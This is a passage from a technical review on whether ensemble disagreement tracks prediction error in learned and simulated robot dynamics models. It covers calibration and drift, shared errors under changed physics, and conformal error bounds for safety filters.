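Li and colleagues plotted disagreement beside prediction error for RWM-U, their learned model of the ANYmal quadruped, but gave no correlation. Singh measured the correlation using the trained network and recordings that Li's group released. The recordings contain ten episodes of walking on flat ground with one gait, totaling 10,000 time steps, or 200 seconds. They probably come from a simulator, because the rows at each reset match what the Isaac Lab simulator writes.

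Singh divided the episodes into 20 non-overlapping trajectories and used those as the sample, because neighbouring stretches of walking are so alike that treating every prediction as separate evidence would overstate the certainty of the results. In each trajectory, the network takes 32 steps as input and then predicts the next 368 (7.4 seconds) from the recorded actions and its own earlier predictions.

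Over the first 100 predicted steps, the rollout length that Li and colleagues use for policy training, the rank correlation between disagreement and total error was 0.90. Both tend to grow during a rollout, so a simple step counter is a useful baseline. Disagreement ranked errors better than the counter at every horizon from eight steps on. It also tracked error better than the size of the movement that the model predicts from one step to the next, which likewise requires no extra computation. On 70 shorter stretches, the ordinary correlation with error over 100 steps was 0.68 for disagreement and 0.40 for movement size.

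Much of this success comes from telling whole rollouts apart. Over 368 steps, the ordinary correlation between disagreement and error was 0.61. It was 0.88 when computed on the averages of the 20 trajectories, but only 0.42 after Singh subtracted the values typical of each trajectory and each step. Disagreement is therefore better at identifying a bad rollout than the bad moments within it. Over 8 or 32 steps, there were too few data to show any effect within rollouts. A penalty meant to discourage a particular action depends on the weaker correlation within rollouts.

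The ensemble's spread was too small throughout. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, instead of the expected 68%. Even at the first step, which starts from the true state, only 16% were, and the spread would have to be 6.6 times wider to reach 68%.

The release does not record which data the network was trained on. If it was trained on these ten episodes, its results on new ones could be worse. When Singh trained similar ensembles, the ratio of error to spread over 100 steps was about a third lower on their training episodes than on new ones.

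### Why the spread is too small

No error has accumulated at the first step, so the members' predictions must be too similar from the start. One reason is that RWM-U's five heads share a trunk, so they all work from the same summary of the robot's history. Singh trained five complete networks separately and compared them with shared-trunk ensembles trained on the same data. Over 100 steps, separate training halved the ratio of error to spread. About 70% of that improvement came from a wider spread and the rest from more accurate predictions.

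The separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. When Singh matched the sizes, the test was too small to confirm the gain. Even the separate networks had first-step coverage of only 50%. All five share a design and data, so they may have some of the remaining error in common.

Coverage is low over longer forecasts mainly because the evaluation code feeds the ensemble mean back to every member, so their differences never build up. When Singh let each member of the released network continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Five separately trained networks run this way reached 60%, but on only four trajectories. Three such networks reached 48% on 20 trajectories.

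RWM-U's training loss also leads individual ensemble members to predict too little noise, because the loss is smallest when the predicted noise is zero. At the first step, the average error was 1,827 times the standard deviation that individual members predicted. When Singh tried the loss on artificial data whose true noise varied 25-fold, the noise estimate was almost constant and 22 times too small, while the standard likelihood loss got the typical level about right.

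This flaw does not explain the low disagreement. RWM-U's penalty uses only the spread of the members' means, and correcting the loss in the separately trained networks did not noticeably improve their coverage. But the flaw would ruin a penalty based on predicted noise, such as MOPO's. It seems to be rare. Singh found such a loss in only one of ten public programs with the same noise design, and it is optional there.

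### One weight for every horizon

Suppose the error is $k$ times the spread $\sigma$, and the designer wants to subtract $c$ from the reward for each unit of error. The right weight on the spread is then $\lambda=ck$. If $k$ is the same everywhere, the designer can find this weight by tuning $\lambda$ without knowing $k$, so a spread that is 6.6 times too small is not a problem in itself.

In Singh's data, however, $k$ grows with the length of the forecast. The table shows the factor that restores 68% coverage. Each of the ten episodes is held out once for testing, and the factor is fitted on the other nine. Each row covers all steps up to the stated horizon.

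| Horizon | Coverage as released | Fitted factor | Coverage with the first-step factor | Coverage with a factor for each horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.02 s) | 16% | 6.3–6.8 | 69% | 69% |
| 8 steps (0.16 s) | 10% | 10–12 | 51% | 68% |
| 32 steps (0.64 s) | 7% | 16–19 | 37% | 68% |
| 100 steps (2 s) | 5% | 29–32 | 27% | 68% |
| 368 steps (7.4 s) | 4% | 40–43 | 21% | 68% |

The $\lambda$ that suits the penalty over 100 steps is nearly five times the $\lambda$ that suits the first step, so any single value makes the penalty too small over 100 steps, too large at the first step, or both.

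A growing $k$ is a serious problem for an error bar on the robot's position, but not necessarily for a per-step penalty, because the errors Singh measured at longer horizons include those carried over from earlier steps. Singh also found that applying the separate factors did not change which rollouts received the largest total penalties.

A direct test of the penalty would need the true next state for states that occur only in the model's predictions. Recordings can't provide this. Lu and colleagues could measure it because their true system was a simulator, which they could start from any state.

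Rescaling at each horizon restored coverage at one standard deviation for the released network, but only 84% of errors over 100 steps then fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%. The large errors that a safety margin has to cover were therefore more common than a Gaussian predicts.

Results were mixed for episodes the model had never seen. After rescaling, Singh's own ensembles had a combined coverage of 67% over 100 steps, but individual results varied widely, and only 72 of 180 were within ten points of the target. The rescaling factors also didn't transfer between models. Swapping them between the released network and Singh's clearly changed coverage by more than ten points in 52 of 72 comparisons. An engineer would probably have to refit them for every new model, and any conformal guarantee would apply only to episodes like those used in the fit.

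Singh did not train any policies, so the effect of the wrong scale on a robot is unknown. Singh also did not test the different rollout that the released code uses for policy training.

### When a model drifts back to familiar states

RWM-U's disagreement grew more slowly than its error. In models that work from camera images, disagreement can even fall while the error grows.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of latent world model used in Dreamer, a popular method that trains policies on rollouts predicted by the model. They trained it on four simulated tasks, such as running and hopping, with five training runs for each. They also trained five small networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much their predictions disagreed. An extra decoder turned latent states into body positions, so they could compare 50-step rollouts with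 what the simulator did under the same actions.

For each run, the researchers chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. In rollouts from the low-disagreement states, disagreement stayed low while the position error grew. In rollouts from the high-disagreement states, disagreement soon fell to the same low level, but error kept accumulating. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate or improved, so the decoder alone can't explain the growing errors.

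Part of the fall in disagreement may be a selection effect, because values chosen for being extreme are usually followed by less extreme ones. That would not explain the rollouts that started with low disagreement and still went wrong.

Berger and colleagues think that the rollouts drift towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well. For example, the real robot may have started to stumble, but after a few steps the model predicts a normal stride. The networks' predictions of what follows a normal stride agree and may be correct, but disagreement about the next step does not indicate that the real robot is in a different state.

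Plots of the latent states showed such a drift on all four tasks, though Berger and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. For comparison, they plotted an ensemble that predicts a running robot's state directly, without images. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable and its disagreement was high, so a penalty on disagreement could have discouraged them.

The image-based models also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. This is probably because a trained policy performs well in most of the states it visits often, so rollouts that drift towards familiar states also drift towards high reward. A policy trained on such rollouts could receive a high reward and a low penalty for actions that would fail in reality.

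Seo and colleagues' filter uses disagreement in a latent model of this kind. Their model predicted that a car in a forbidden region would jump to a safe place, which looks like the same behaviour. A filter can still catch such a rollout if disagreement exceeds its threshold during the jump, whereas a penalty summed over the rollout would include only a short peak. Both could miss a gradual drift with no unusual step. Berger and colleagues added neither a penalty nor a filter, so they did not measure how much either would help, or how the drift affects safety.

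### Ranking under random actions

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that disagreement can fail even to rank prediction errors when the robot acts in an unfamiliar way. The study used five predictors for a simulated running robot, which shared an image encoder but started from different random weights. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, the rank correlation between disagreement and the error in predicted image features was 0.678. With random actions it was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a finer test, the ranking got worse as the starting situations became less familiar, and also as the actions did.

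The value of 0.027 describes only the order within the random-action group, so disagreement may still be higher for random actions as a whole. A threshold could then reject most of them, but it could not separate the ones the model predicts well from the ones it predicts badly. This is a problem for a filter that has to screen actions from an erratic policy, such as one at the start of training.

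Other types of model gave different results. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar situations, the rank correlation was 0.776 for TD-MPC2 and 0.417 for LeWorldModel, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another.

One possible remedy is to combine disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. Vakalis weighted the two equally, which raised the rank correlation by 0.024 for the five predictors used to develop the score. Applied unchanged to the other models, the combined score ranked errors slightly worse than disagreement alone, by 0.020 for TD-MPC2 and 0.028 for LeWorldModel. Distance alone did much worse, with correlations of 0.521 and 0.140. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that distance from the data is not the same as error.

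How well disagreement tracks error may also depend on which error is measured. In a separate test, Vakalis compared the effects of short motor commands predicted by three LeWorldModel networks with the real effects. The predicted change in the overall image features was close to the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the predicted change that represented the robot's speed was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and almost unrelated to the real effect. Predicting no change in speed would have been more accurate. Disagreement could therefore rank overall feature errors well but still miss errors in speed, even when a safety limit depends on it.

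Vakalis measured these rankings only for five-step predictions on one running task, and did not test whether they affect a policy's return or safety.

### Does better ranking produce a better policy?

Of these four teams, only Lu and colleagues trained policies with a disagreement penalty. They used 20-step rollouts, compared with at most five steps in MOPO, and penalized the total standard deviation with an automatically adjusted weight. Their policies scored 43% higher on average than MOPO's, even though they used the same settings on every dataset and MOPO's settings were tuned separately for each task.

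Lu and colleagues then searched for the best settings on each of 12 datasets. The chosen rollout lengths ranged from 5 to 47 steps and the penalty weights from 0.2 to 39. Long rollouts often worked well with a large weight. Lu and colleagues attribute this to large one-step errors occurring in isolated spikes, after which the model could return to valid states and predictions, so penalizing the spikes makes the rest of a long rollout usable. But their replay restarted the simulator from every predicted state, so it would not show the problem Berger and colleagues describe, where the model returns to a plausible state that the real robot is not in.

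The search also showed that returns depend on more than how a measure ranks situations. The variance and the standard deviation order situations in almost the same way, and their rank correlations with error were nearly identical. But penalizing the variance never gave high returns on Hopper, and on HalfCheetah it worked much better than penalizing the standard deviation. The two measures differ in how heavily they weight large disagreements relative to small ones.

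These results concern return, which reflects some failures because a hopper that falls early earns less. However, Lu and colleagues did not count unsafe events or set a cost budget. None of the four studies measured how a policy's safety depends on the ranking or the scale of the disagreement used to train it.

These studies also all tested learned models, not simulator ensembles. The experiments with SPiDR did not show whether its simulators disagreed most in the states where their predictions were most wrong.

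## When are all the models wrong together?

An error that all ensemble members share stays in their mean prediction and adds nothing to their spread, as the error identity showed. In sim-to-real transfer, shared errors are likely to be largest when the real physics differ from everything used to build the models, for example on a wet floor, under a heavy load or with a worn gearbox. Whether disagreement rises in such cases depends on the kind of change.

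### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar physics

In a *change in inputs*, the robot meets states and actions that are rare in the training data, such as walking faster than in any recording, but the physics stays the same. In a *change in dynamics*, the same state and action lead to a different next state, as when a floor turns slippery. Statisticians call the first *covariate shift* and the second *concept shift*.

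The members of a learned ensemble may disagree on inputs unlike their training data, because the data do not determine their predictions there. But a change in dynamics alone does not alter their disagreement $v(s,a)$, which is a fixed function of the state and action once training ends. For the same state and action, it has the same value on a wet floor as on a dry one. This could explain the earlier example, in which all five members predicted about 1.00 cm and the robot moved 1.20 cm, if the members were trained on a dry floor and the robot then slid on a wet one.

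Disagreement can still rise indirectly, because a slipping robot may soon lean in ways that no recording contains, which changes the models' inputs. If a model also receives the last few states, it can use them as evidence of a slippery floor, since the robot moves differently there than on a dry one, but only if it has learned to do so.

### A slippery floor that lowered disagreement

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They used DINO-WM, a world model in which a fixed image encoder turns each camera frame into a list of features and a smaller network predicts the features of the next frame. They trained three of these predictors on resampled sets of 4,000 episodes. Each predictor receives the last three frames, the actions, and the pusher's position and velocity as numbers, but information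 about the block's motion is available only in the images.

A separate network, called a probe, converts the predicted features into a block position, so error is measured in pixels instead of feature units. The block is 120 pixels wide in a 512-pixel frame.

They ran 200 pairs of rollouts. The two rollouts in each pair had the same starting state and actions, but in one, something changed partway through. The predictors forecast one step ahead from the latest three real frames. (If a planner instead uses them to predict a whole rollout from one frame, they get no new real frames, so a later change in the world can't affect their disagreement.) The table gives each quantity in the changed rollout divided by its value in the unchanged one.

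| Change | Error in block position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Block shoved by 80 pixels, at that step | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | 1.04 | 1.13 |

The 1.04 for lighting comes from the probe, since the block moved exactly as before. The lighting change therefore raised disagreement more than any change in the physics did. Disagreement could not have changed at the step of the shove, because the predictors had not yet received an image of it. Two steps later, when their input showed the displaced block, disagreement fell to 0.74 of its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts went off in only 2% of those on the slippery floor. However, the difference between each prediction and the frame that followed rose to 2.08 times its normal level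 on that floor.

Disagreement normally rises when the block moves further, so differences in block motion could have distorted these comparisons. The block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, which should have raised disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement fell at every level of movement.

Model disagreement was a useful signal in familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with position error was 0.56 one step ahead, but fell to 0.22 by step 15 of imagined rollouts. Disagreement still kept growing for all 50 steps, unlike in the models that Berger and colleagues studied. Even when the inputs changed, disagreement rose only slightly. With unfamiliar action sequences, it was 1.2 times as large after ten imagined steps, while the error was 2.6 times as large.

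### Why the predictors had nothing to disagree about

The image features contained some evidence of the slippery floor. A small classifier, given the features of two three-frame sequences, one changed and one unchanged, picked out the changed one 77% of the time. The predictors could have used the same evidence, so Khan and Šiljak altered the predictors' input to test whether they did.

They replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion from the input, and kept the real actions. On the slippery floor, the block had typically moved 46 pixels over the three frames, so a predictor that used this motion should have become much less accurate. But the feature error rose by only 2–3% for the three predictors, and it fell by 2.5% for the fully trained model released by DINO-WM's developers.

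In a second version, they replaced the earlier frames with frames from a different rollout. Feature error rose by 6–65% and disagreement by 24–28%. So the predictors did use the earlier frames, but they made almost no use of the block's motion between them.

This happens because a predictor can fit the training recordings very well without estimating the block's speed or the friction of the floor. In the recordings, the block moves only while the pusher is touching it, so the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame. The recordings also contain only one level of friction.

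More varied initial weights would not solve this. If no member's prediction depends on the block's past motion, neither does the spread of their predictions, however many members there are. Results from Vakalis suggest that different initial weights are not enough. The five predictors in that study also had to forecast how short motor commands would change the running robot's speed. A simple readout explained about 39% of the variation in these effects when it used features from the real outcome, but at most 6% when it used the features predicted by any of the five. All five missed most of the effect, though they may still have been wrong in different directions.

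Ignoring motion explains why disagreement did not rise on the slippery floor, but not why it fell by a quarter. It may have fallen because the block often slid away from the pusher. In the training data, a block stays still when the pusher isn't touching it, which is easy to predict, so the members would agree that it stays still.

Khan and Šiljak worry most that they trained the three predictors for only about 5% as many steps as the released model. Better-trained members would disagree less overall, but the results are ratios, and the released model also ignored the block's motion. The probe is another weak point, because its typical error was 4.8 pixels, compared with 7.9 for the predictors. Correcting for the probe's error raised the slippery-floor ratio from 2.79 to 3.04. The study covers one task and one image encoder in a simulator without randomness. Models whose state includes the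 block's velocity, such as those of Kidambi and colleagues, might respond differently, because a block that slides on its own would be an unfamiliar input.

### Physics that every simulator leaves out

Simulators in an ensemble disagree about friction if the engineer varies it, but varying other parameters, however widely, won't produce disagreement about an effect that every simulator omits. As and colleagues therefore consider the ensemble's variance a good proxy for model error especially when the real system is close to the simulated ones.

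Simulators omit many physical effects. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists bending parts, play between gear teeth, wear and fluid dynamics. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) adds changes in friction and softness caused by moisture or surface texture.

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that failed because its training simulation left out static friction. They trained policies for Saturn Lite, a six-legged robot weighing 32 kg, and randomized the usual joint properties, such as inertia, damping and motor strength. A policy trained this way worked well in Webots, a second simulator, but the real robot could only walk backwards and fell when walking forwards.

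The simulators lacked static friction, the resistance a motor must overcome before a joint moves. In most robots it is small enough to ignore, but in Saturn Lite's lower-leg motors it was 0.44 newton-metres, about nine times as much as in a Unitree Go1. Much of it came from waterproof seals. A torque of 0.4 newton-metres would leave the real joint still, but every simulator would predict that it turns. Varying the inertia changes only how quickly the simulated joint turns, so the simulators could agree closely about a movement that would not happen.

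The problem did not appear in the Webots test, presumably because that simulation also left out static friction. When Hu and colleagues added it to the randomization, the real robot walked steadily and climbed stairs. They did not report success rates for these results or measure disagreement.

A penalty that discourages forceful actions can sometimes protect a robot from an effect that the simulators omit, as SPiDR's penalty may have done when the pole length changed. But gentler actions would be the wrong response to static friction, because a small torque may not move the joint at all.

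### How a policy finds the shared errors

Even if shared errors are rare, a policy may rely on them, because training selects for the highest predicted return. Suppose that 1,000 plans would each have a return of 100 in reality, and that all ensemble members make the same error in predicting each plan's return. If these errors are independent across plans, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, a randomly chosen plan has a predicted return of 100 on average, but the plan that looks best has a predicted return of about 116. A disagreement penalty doesn't help, because the members agree about every plan.

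Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, call this problem *model exploitation*. As in UPSi, they use a learned ensemble only where its members agree closely enough. They assume that the members' predictions are unbiased there, meaning that their errors tend to cancel when averaged. If the members share an error, this assumption fails, and the policy can exploit the error without leaving the permitted region.

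For example, simulators often cap torque at the motor's limit. According to *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), policies can exploit this and then trip the real robot's overcurrent protection when it brakes hard. The remedy was a penalty on braking power above 150 watts, which the engineers could write only because they knew about the flaw. An ensemble of simulators that all capped torque in the same way would not disagree about such a movement.

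Learned models also have flaws that a policy can exploit. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of a two-legged robot on data from a single finished policy. The model predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in the physics simulator. The researchers then collected the same amount of data, 40,000 transitions, from more policies. On a normalised scale, policies trained in the resulting models scored 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with data from 50 and 0.90 with data from 320. Varied behaviour exposes errors that data from one policy would leave hidden, but recordings made on only one floor still contain no information about other floors.

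Dai and colleagues also varied the disagreement penalty. In simulated tests on a slippery floor, policies succeeded in 77.6% of runs without a penalty, 93.6% with a moderate one and 60.4% with one ten times as strong. The moderate penalty therefore prevented some failures, but when they kept it and lengthened the training rollouts from 100 steps to 1,000, success fell to 12.6%. They attribute the drop to accumulated model error, which the policy evidently did not avoid despite the penalty.

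### Varying the physics

The most direct remedy is to train on more kinds of physics. Khan and Šiljak think that training across several levels of friction would very likely fix their slippery-floor case. But training would still not teach the predictors about anything that stayed constant, and the next real environment may differ in one of those ways.

For a learned ensemble, varied data may not raise disagreement. If the recordings mix dry and wet floors and the model can't tell which floor the robot is on, every member will learn roughly the same mean movement, with more noise around it because the outcomes vary. This uncertainty appears in the aleatoric term rather than the epistemic one, so a penalty on the spread of the means misses it.

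Adding the missing effect to a simulator ensemble makes the members disagree about it, but it can make training harder. When Hu and colleagues gave the simulated joints their measured static friction, the robot learned to stand still, probably because the small, random movements of early training could not overcome the friction. They solved this by varying the friction from zero to 1.2 times the measured value, so some simulated robots moved easily.

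Very wide ranges can also make a policy worse. Dai and colleagues tested their 19 kg robot in simulation with a 15 kg load. With a policy trained on loads of up to 20 kg and a wide range of floor friction, the robot stayed upright only by walking on its knees, so they counted every run as a failure. A range also has to contain the real conditions. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), this is why engineers usually start by building a simulator close to reality.

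### Using different kinds of model

Simulators built on different physics engines can differ in ways that no shared parameter controls, such as how they calculate contact forces. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to imitate 14 movements in three engines at once and then tested it in a fourth, MuJoCo. They used no parameter randomization in this test.

| Training engines | Success in MuJoCo |
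|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

Training in all three engines gave the best result, but it was only 6.4 percentage points better than training in IsaacGym alone. Training in IsaacSim and Genesis together did slightly worse than training in Genesis alone, so adding an engine does not always help. Lei and colleagues also ran policies from several engine combinations on a real Unitree G1 and say every deployment was successful, but they give no figures. They did not measure disagreement between the engines.

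Their theorem states that a mixture of engines has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single one. It assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than every single engine. We can check what this requires when the engines and the real system are deterministic. If engine $i$ has weight $w_i$ and predicts $f_i$, and the real next state is $f$, the Wasserstein distance between the mixture and reality is

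$$W(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,\lVert f_i(s,a)-f(s,a)\rVert.$$

The mixture's error is a weighted average of the engines' errors, so for a given state and action it can't be smaller than the best engine's error. A mixture can have a smaller worst-case error than every engine in it only if the engines go wrong in different places. Suppose one engine is off by 10 mm when a foot lands and exact when it pushes off, while another is exact at landing and off by 10 mm at push-off. An equal mixture is off by 5 mm in both cases, which halves the worst error. But if both engines omit a motor delay and are off by 10 mm at landing, the mixture is also off by 10 mm there.

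Learned ensembles can also become more varied. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses 100 networks because its authors thought five were too few for long rollouts. Adding networks makes the estimate of the spread more reliable, but they all learn from the same recordings.

*Randomised priors* change the members more deeply, by adding the output of a fixed random network to that of each member's trained network. The trained network learns to cancel the random output on the recorded data, but elsewhere the random outputs remain and make the members disagree. A random network's output depends on the block's motion whether or not that motion is useful in training. The recordings contain no block sliding on its own, so the trained networks have not learned to cancel the random outputs for that motion, and disagreement might rise when it occurs.

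This is a reason to test randomised priors, even though different initial weights are unlikely to help. Khan and Šiljak doubt that more diversity would be enough, but propose randomised priors and different image encoders as a control experiment. Even if the method worked, it would detect any unusual motion, including harmless motion.

### Inferring the physics from recent motion

A controller can also estimate the current physics from the robot's recent behavior. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) describes this as a way to avoid the compromise policy that domain randomization produces. In *rapid motor adaptation* (RMA), a widely used method, a network learns in simulation to estimate a summary of hidden conditions, such as load and friction, from about half a second of states and actions. The policy receives this summary as an extra input.

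In Dai and colleagues' simulations, RMA succeeded in 70% of tests with the 15 kg load and 95% on a slippery floor, even with the same wide range of loads and friction that made the ordinary policy walk on its knees. Their own learned dynamics model uses a similar summary, called a dynamics embedding. Removing it lowered the resulting policies' success by 10.8 percentage points with the load and 13.6 on the slippery floor.

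However, Hu and colleagues used RMA in all their experiments, and Saturn Lite still fell when static friction was missing from training. The robot worked only after they added it. Training doesn't teach a network to recognise a type of variation that the training data lacks. Khan and Šiljak's predictors had a related problem, since they received three frames of history but their training did little to make them use the block's motion. A dynamics model therefore needs both the history and training data in which the history matters.

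As the next test, Khan and Šiljak suggest giving a predictor the object's motion, or a way to infer the dynamics from a short history. With both, disagreement might respond to a change in dynamics. If a floor is more slippery than any in training, the recent motion will differ from the training data, and the ensemble members may make different predictions from it.

Any such signal would arrive only after the robot had begun to slip. At 50 steps per second, half a second of history is 25 steps, and a walking robot may fall in less time than that. A robot that must be safe on its first step still depends on caution its designer built in.

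## What can data from the real system add?

Recordings from the real robot can be used to measure the ensemble's prediction errors, which model disagreement only estimates. Even a few episodes are enough to show how many times larger those errors are than the disagreement.

### Scaling the spread with held-out episodes

*Split conformal prediction* turns past errors into a limit on future ones without assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. The engineer sets aside $n$ episodes that played no part in training the models. At every step of an episode, a program divides the observed error by the spread, and the largest of these ratios is the episode's score. The scaling factor is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ scores, with

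$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of future episodes in which the limit may fail. The controller then multiplies every future spread by this factor.

With 19 episodes and 95% coverage, $k$ is 19, so the factor is the largest score. If that score is 14, the limit on the error is 0.20 cm at a step where the members' standard deviation is 0.014 cm. For 90% coverage, $k$ is 18 and the factor is the second-largest score, say 9. With only 18 episodes, $k$ for 95% coverage would still be 19, but there are only 18 scores, so no finite factor would be enough. Coverage of 99% requires at least 99 episodes.

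The rule works because, if the next episode comes from the same conditions as the 19 recorded ones, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest score, so the new episode exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the disagreement tracks the error poorly, and dividing the error by a constant instead would give the same coverage. Disagreement that tracks the error well makes the limit narrow where the models are accurate, but poor tracking can make the limit too wide to use. If the members agree to within 0.01 cm while the robot slides 10 cm on a wet patch, that episode's score is at least 1,000, and the limit at a step with a spread of 0.1 cm becomes at least a metre.

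*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) similarly combines conformal error bounds with a learned covariance that varies with the state and the command, and passes the bounds to a predictive controller. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras et al., 2025) trains and calibrates an ensemble on recordings of real pedestrians. In driving simulations, its detector for unfamiliar behaviour was as accurate as the theory predicted.

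The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer could have drawn, as *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) points out. A particular set may contain only easy episodes. With 19 episodes, the true coverage has a 14% chance of being below 90%.

### When the coverage no longer applies

The guarantee requires future episodes to resemble the calibration episodes, but engineers usually calibrate a model to change the policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as circular because the error limit determines the policy, which in turn determines which errors occur.

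Their counterexample has one state variable, $x$, which must not become negative. The model predicts that a command $u$ moves the system at speed $u$, but the real system moves in the opposite direction, at speed $-(1+x)u$. The calibration policy issues a constant negative command, so the real system moves away from the boundary and stays safe. The model's errors on this data give a conformal limit $r$. A safety filter that uses this limit requires a command of at least $r$ at the boundary to ensure that the system moves inwards, but this command moves the real system outwards at a speed of at least $r$. Increasing $r$ would not help, because the model's error at the boundary is twice the command, and so at least $2r$.

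After each policy update, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrate with data from the current policy and add an allowance for how much the next update could increase the error. To calculate the allowance, they need to know how strongly the system's path responds to a change in the policy. According to *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), the controller affects a linear model's prediction error only through the error in the model's coefficients, so a policy change affects the prediction error less when the model is accurate. The factor is also specific to one model, as Singh found when swapping factors between ensembles.

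Treating each time step as a separate sample overstates the amount of data. A single episode of 400 steps would appear to justify 99.7% coverage, although the robot has walked on only one floor. Counted as one sample, the episode justifies 50%. Coverage per step is also a weaker guarantee, since a limit that holds at 95% of steps fails, on average, at 20 steps in a 400-step episode.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calibrates a separate limit for each time step across many episodes, so the limit can widen as the forecast gets longer. This takes more data than calibrating a single score for the whole episode. If the engineer adds up the failure probabilities, covering all of 100 steps with 95% probability allows each step a failure rate of 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 episodes, compared with 19 for the single score.

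Finally, a limit with high average coverage can still fail at particular states. If 4% of a robot's steps are at stair edges, the limit can fail at every stair edge and still hold for 96% of steps. *ConDR* (2026), a method for computing safe sets with neural networks, checks 200,000 randomly drawn points and obtains a limit that holds for 99% of the sampling distribution. Its formal safety result requires the limit to hold everywhere, so *ConDR* does not treat the adjusted safe set as a formal certificate.

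Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that, for a safety argument, the limit has to hold only along the path the system actually takes, not in every state. A whole-episode score measures whether it does. But the 5% of episodes that may exceed the limit could include every episode on a wet floor.

### Watching the error while the robot runs

A running robot can also measure its model's latest error directly, by comparing the predicted state with the observed one after each step. The difference is called the *residual*. On the slippery floor that Khan and Šiljak simulated, the residual in image features doubled while model disagreement fell.

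Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a safety filter on this signal for robots that work from camera images. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one inferred from the new image. It uses recent distances to draw a ball around the next prediction, searches the ball for the latent state with the lowest safety value, and lets the robot act only if that value is high enough.

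The radius of the ball comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, which keeps adjusting the permitted miss rate. After step $t$,

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use a target of $\alpha=0.2$ and a step size of $\eta=0.05$. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the ball, and a hit raises it by 0.01. From the starting value, five misses in a row bring $\alpha_t$ to zero, and the radius goes to its maximum. At the robot's 15 steps per second, that takes a third of a second. Large new errors can widen the ball sooner, because they also enter the list from which the filter computes the radius.

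In Cao and Bansal's first test, a simulated car drove into a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in any training data. The disagreement score of UNISafe, Seo and colleagues' filter, was about the same inside and outside the zone and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The residual rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time. This is a second case in which changed physics barely affected disagreement, this time with a different task and world model.

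The hardware test used a Franka Panda arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, because the movement was unfamiliar to the ensemble. When the images arrived ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late, the predictions were wrong but looked ordinary, and the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. The slippery car result is more relevant here, because delayed images are a sensor fault rather than a change in physics.

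In simulations of a more complicated arm task with similar faults, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often.

The statistical guarantee is weak. With the hardware settings, Theorem 1 limits the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius to $0.45+17/T$ in an episode of $T$ steps, with a probability of at least 75%. In a 100-step episode, this allows the error to exceed the radius on 62 steps. The theorem also assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration episodes, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) objects more generally that the guarantees of adaptive methods hold only on average over time. A filter can therefore meet such a guarantee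 even if its errors are concentrated in the second when the robot hits a wall.

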